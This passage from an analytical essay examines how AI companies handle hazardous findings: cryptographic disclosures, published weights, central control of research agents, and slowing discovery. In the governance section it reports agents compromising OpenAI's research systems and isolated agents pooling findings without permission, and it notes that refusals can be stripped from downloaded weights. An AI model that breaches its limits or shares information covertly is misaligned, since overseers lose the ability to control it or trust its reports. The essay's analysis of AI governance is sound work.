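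Companies can avoid the problem by not letting copies of an AI publish anything, which leaves the people in charge to decide what to publish. After OpenAI produced its mathematical results, it asked several mathematicians to form an advisory board, but they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. AGMAI publishes its advice but has no power over any company's decisions. OpenAI followed some of its recommendations but did not publish the prompts it had used.

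In another case, OpenAI gave outsiders more influence. It announced on 26 October that its model had proved a result about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. The physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct and were not judging whether it was dangerous. A similar committee could review hazards, but its members would also come to hold the dangerous knowledge.

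If customers can use the model to make the finding themselves, the company is no longer the only one deciding whether to publish it. If an average of ten customers a year make the finding, as in the earlier example, and each uses their own judgment to decide whether to publish, the chance that at least one publishes a finding with a V* of −1 is about 80% a year. The customers' errors may be more independent than those of copies of the model, unless they all ask the model whether to publish.

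A company loses all control over a model once it publishes the weights. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that in March 2026 the best closed model led the best model with published weights by 3.3% in a ranking based on users' votes, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The closed model had 1,503 rating points, so a 3.3% lead would mean that users preferred it in about 57% of comparisons. But the ranking measures what people like in a chatbot, and the gap may be much larger for difficult research.

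### How companies have handled hazardous findings

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair flaws, and withheld the details of unrepaired ones. Private warning of this kind worked best in the comparison of disclosure policies, but AI may find flaws faster than people can fix them. Suppose a model finds a thousand flaws in one day and programmers repair a hundred a month, so that the last repair comes ten months later. If attackers find each unrepaired flaw at a rate of 20% a year, they will find about 80 of the thousand before programmers repair those flaws.

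Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography, spending about $100,000 on computing. In July it published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a common encryption standard. Neither attack affected a system in use. The Information's *OpenAI's Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that after OpenAI's October release, some of the world's leading cryptographers worried that AI would find new ways to break codes.

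Less than two months later, Anthropic published four papers about lattice-based cryptography, which organisations are adopting because they expect it to withstand future quantum computers. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind two American standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by an independent group of cryptographers, explains that the attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already far beyond anyone's reach. The number of quantum operations it requires has at least 302 digits. The attack matters in theory because it implies that longer keys add less security than experts had believed.

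Publication therefore gave attackers nothing they could use at the time. Defenders learned that one family of lattice methods may have a weakness, and the other three papers increased confidence in a slower family. Supporters of open research would expect the same search to produce both a potential hazard and evidence for a defence. CIRG recommended continuing the move to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the systems they replace. It also expects researchers to improve the attack soon, so publication could eventually help attackers if the attack becomes practical.

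Anthropic shared the papers with several of the group's members on 16 November, two weeks before publishing them, and also informed the US government. The contents stayed private, but news that the papers existed got out. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on 27 November about a coming breakthrough that would not endanger systems in use. Two days later, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website, and people began to speculate.

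The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, told the public that the result did not affect the major cryptocurrencies. In The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), he asks why Anthropic had left this reassurance to "random folks like me". A short official statement about which systems were safe could have prevented much of the alarm without revealing the method. At Grimes's highest leak rate, a secret known to fifty people would have only about a 0.05% chance of being exposed within two weeks. Nobody has published the number of people who knew about the papers, but Grimes's estimates are a poor guide to how soon hints about an exciting technical result will emerge.

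This was an easy test, because the attack was impractical. Organisations would have needed years to respond to a practical attack, and might have had only days of warning. Basu and Sabin report that many organisations do not know which cryptographic methods they use, and that some would have to replace equipment. Chowdhary (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* that Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and others joined the National Security Agency in urging a fast move to quantum-resistant methods.

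Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether they are withholding more dangerous results. On 25 November, Aaronson wrote that he was "virtually certain" they had unpublished cryptographic "bombshells". The lattice papers came out five days later and may be part of what he had heard about. As of late November, AI had not publicly broken any widely used modern encryption method. That is weak evidence about secret results, because a company that found such an attack would have good reason not to disclose it.

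### Whether AI search is easier to govern than human science

The case for central control begins with the difficulty of coordinating people. Szilard had to persuade physicists in several countries, one at a time, and Joliot's refusal was enough to make his effort fail. When OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that training depended on and restored it with more restrictions. No government could stop the work of thousands of human scientists that quickly.

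A company can also record what its agents do, and a change to a model's training can make every copy refuse a dangerous task. An AI agent doesn't need tenure or have colleagues to impress, so two of the ways Bostrom's imaginary secret leaks may not apply to it. If copies share the same errors, a company can learn about all of them by testing a few, whereas it has to check the background of each human scientist separately.

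Perhaps the biggest advantage is control over what agents search for, because having fewer searchers lowers the danger only up to a point. A company that assigns agents thousands of problems could leave out dangerous subjects and add defensive ones, a form of differential technological development. It would still have to guess where the hazards were, and an agent could discover one unexpectedly, as the Australian mouse researchers did.

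These advantages depend on agents doing what their developers intend. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had pooled their findings in July. A company cannot count the holders of a finding if agents pass it on without permission, and agents that share information no longer make independent decisions. One incident does not show how often this happens, but a company with thousands of agents has to prevent even rare failures.

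AI researchers can also produce results faster than people can check them for dangers. OpenAI's mathematical model resolved more than 100 open problems in less time than a typical journal takes to review one paper. A committee that spent a day on each result would need over a year to get through 372 groups of them. The company could use AI to screen the results, but a screening model that shared the researcher model's errors would miss the same dangers.

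Central control also lasts only until others can do the same work. Suppose one company's model can make a hazardous finding today, and a model with published weights will be able to make it in a year. Refusals and restricted access then give defenders a year. That is enough time if the defence is a software patch that takes a month, but not if people need five years to replace equipment. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has one can change it so that it no longer refuses requests.

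The risk also depends on how the company behaves. Like the director of the secret laboratory, a few executives who can stop a search can also hide its results, and competition gives them a reason to publish early or to continue when they should stop. So far, outsiders have had to rely mostly on the figures companies choose to release.

On this evidence, AI search seems easier to govern than human science as long as only a few companies can do it and their agents stay within the limits set for them. The first condition weakens as rivals and published models improve, and the second had already failed by July 2026.

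### Slowing the pace of discovery

Some people in the industry want to slow the search. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes AI companies will slow down voluntarily and has called for mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global way to slow or temporarily pause developing the most advanced AI. Verification matters because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals but has only a limited effect on when someone makes a discovery.

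The race between a hazard and a defence shows how limited it is. Suppose four companies each have a 10% chance per year of finding a hazard, the defence is equally easy to find, and people need five years to deploy the defence.

| Policy | Chance that the hazard arrives before the defence is ready |
|---|---|
| All four companies continue | 93% |
| One company stops | 89% |
| All four halve their pace | 82% |
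| All four continue, but deployment takes one year | 66% |

In this example, coordinated slowing helps more than one company's pause, but deploying replacement encryption faster helps most. AI could help by finding where the weak encryption method is in use or by writing the replacement software, although it could do less about equipment that people must replace by hand. When nobody has identified the hazard, a slower search helps in a different way, by giving institutions more time to prepare for dangers in general.

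OpenAI's experience also shows that restricting one model may hardly slow a company's research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened controls on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power it allocated to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, fell by 59.2% for Astra-class models but rose by 17.2% for other models. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

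The search may have slowed by more than that, since the other models were probably less able to make the hardest discoveries. Restricting the most capable model can therefore delay findings that only it could make, while findings that older models can make may come sooner because those models receive more computing power. OpenAI concludes that discussions about pace should also cover what companies do with the computing power that new controls free up. Companies could use it to look for defences, which would improve the odds in the race as well as slow the search for hazards.
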